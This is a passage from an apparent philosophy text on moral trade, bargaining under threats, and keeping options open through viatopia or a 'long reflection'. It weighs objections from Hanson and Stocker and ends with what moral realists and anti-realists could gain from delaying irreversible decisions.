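Sometimes a deal depends on a detail that the parties haven't made clear. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) contrasts people who think a great future must remain recognisably human with people who think it must belong to radically different successors. If the first group only wants a flourishing human civilisation to exist somewhere, the two groups might divide up the galaxies. If the first group thinks a civilisation of machines would be bad anywhere, they have much less to trade.

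A and B also share a planet, so B can't escape the risk of extinction by living in a region that has decided to wait. People can't divide a danger that affects everyone the way they can divide territory or money, so a bargain over it has to set a single common policy, with some compensation for whoever likes it less.

The most serious problem that Moorhouse and MacAskill raise is threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless a person who does care pays him. Whether she pays or refuses, she will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without him. If bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, even a small amount of resources spent carrying out threats could cancel most of what trade achieves. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the problem in depth, and that people are reluctant to publish on it because learning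 about threats can make them more likely.

Trade also favours whoever has something to offer. Digital minds or future people may have no resources, so they would depend on somebody who cares about them. Forethought points out that if a few people hold nearly all the power, there is less chance that any of them has the right values and could bargain for those without resources. A majority that decides everything by vote may ban things that it barely cares about but a minority values highly.

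A person can stand firm about what is right and still bargain to get it. So Enoch's principle that we may stand firm in a moral conflict does not rule out bargaining, though it seems to support people who feel that it is wrong to bargain about certain values at all. When the British government abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid slave owners £20 million in compensation. An abolitionist could consistently think that the owners deserved nothing and vote for the payment because it would free people sooner. She could also worry that paying them would encourage others to demand money to stop doing wrong.

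### Keeping options open

If people may later come to better values or better bargains, it makes sense to avoid steps nobody can undo. MacAskill uses the word *viatopia* for a society that is well placed to reach an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would probably have a very low risk of extinction, many different moral outlooks and careful procedures for making its largest decisions. Its members wouldn't need to agree in advance on which future to aim for.

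A more ambitious proposal is the *long reflection*. MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020) reproduces a definition from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which describes a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before it takes an irreversible step such as spreading to the stars. Ord has suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill once mentioned a million years.

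The minister can calculate what moral reflection would be worth to her. If she could learn for certain, before choosing, whether A's or B's values were right, she would proceed if A's were right and delay if B's were. Her expected score would be 0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × 38 = 58.4. Without that knowledge she would delay and expect 57.2, so the knowledge is worth 1.2 points. If both advisers put extinction at −100, the knowledge is worth nothing, because she would delay whatever she learned. MacAskill and colleagues make the general point that moral information, like a weather forecast, is valuable only if it might change what someone does.

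Reflection can also go wrong. If it might leave society stuck for ever in a stagnant condition that scores 30 by both advisers' values, the minister should reflect only when the chance of that is below about 4 per cent. She might accept a much higher risk if she thought reflection could reveal a future far better than any on her list. MacAskill thinks we are in this situation, since he believes we have almost no idea what the best possible futures would be like.

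Hanson's (2021) central concern in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* is that society could get stuck. He argues that preventing all irreversible change for a very long time, and allowing only what philosophical discussion required, would itself change society enormously, particularly how people feel about change. He sees a very real possibility that such a regime would never end, because the people deciding when to stop reflecting would have grown up in a society whose main purpose was to prevent bold decisions.

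Stocker (2020), whose criticism Hanson draws on, doubted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity could reach or sustain such a period. Part of the difficulty, according to the EA Forum's entry *Long reflection*, is that a society would have to make the same large decisions that the reflection is supposed to inform before the reflection could begin. For example, someone would have to decide who may punish a country that launches a starship without permission.

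*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress could damage people's ability to reason and to improve morally. If so, a society might be less wise after its reflection than before.

Ord doesn't want a single world government, partly because it could become totalitarian or make bad values permanent. He suggests the bare minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone else. This answers part of Hanson's objection, but rules meant to prevent every irreversible step as well as every catastrophe would have to be much stricter. Another reply to Hanson is that most of human history was static compared with the last two centuries, and people managed to live with that.

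The dispute is also partly about values. Hanson thinks an unrestricted Age of Em would be better than endless reflection, and he doubts that the restrictions people might agree on after reflecting would improve it. Someone who finds the em world horrifying could accept his estimate of the risk and still prefer to take that risk. On the other side, *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans aren't ready for extremely powerful technology, because they are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are. This is a reason to wait, but also to doubt that people would use the time well.

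MacAskill's more modest ways of keeping options open include preventing autocracy after advanced AI arrives, slowing the most rapid phase of AI progress, and making explicitly temporary commitments. A treaty that halts a technology for twenty years and then expires unless its members renew it carries less risk of permanent stagnation than a ban with no end date. It also protects less, because what people feared may happen once the treaty expires.

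### What realists and anti-realists could gain from waiting

A and B could both learn more about the facts. If another five years of research would show whether near-total automation leaves people lonely, they have the same reason to wait for the results, whatever they think about metaethics.

A realist can also hope to discover truths about value. A naturalist might learn from experiments what people want for themselves once they have lived in different ways, and a non-naturalist might find a better argument. But if Street is right that evolution shaped our basic values without regard to any stance-independent truth, a million years of reasoning from those values might only make the same mistakes more consistent. A realist therefore needs some reason to think that reflection leads towards the truth, as well as a hope that people will act on what they find.

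An anti-realist can't expect to discover truths of that kind, but she can find out that two of her values conflict, or that she favoured something only because she misunderstood it. She may also use the time to look for people to bargain with. None of this requires anyone else to come to share her values, and some of it might take only a few months.

Waiting has a disadvantage for an anti-realist that a realist may not recognise. Suppose the government puts off a decision about street cameras for forty years while it runs a large trial, and by the end most voters have grown up with cameras and like them. A realist who opposed the cameras can wonder whether the voters have discovered that she was wrong, whereas an anti-realist who opposed them may see only that people with different values now outnumber her. An anti-realist who expected this had a reason to insist on a vote at the start, or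 at least on keeping some towns without cameras, so that the voters would include people who knew what it was like to live unobserved.
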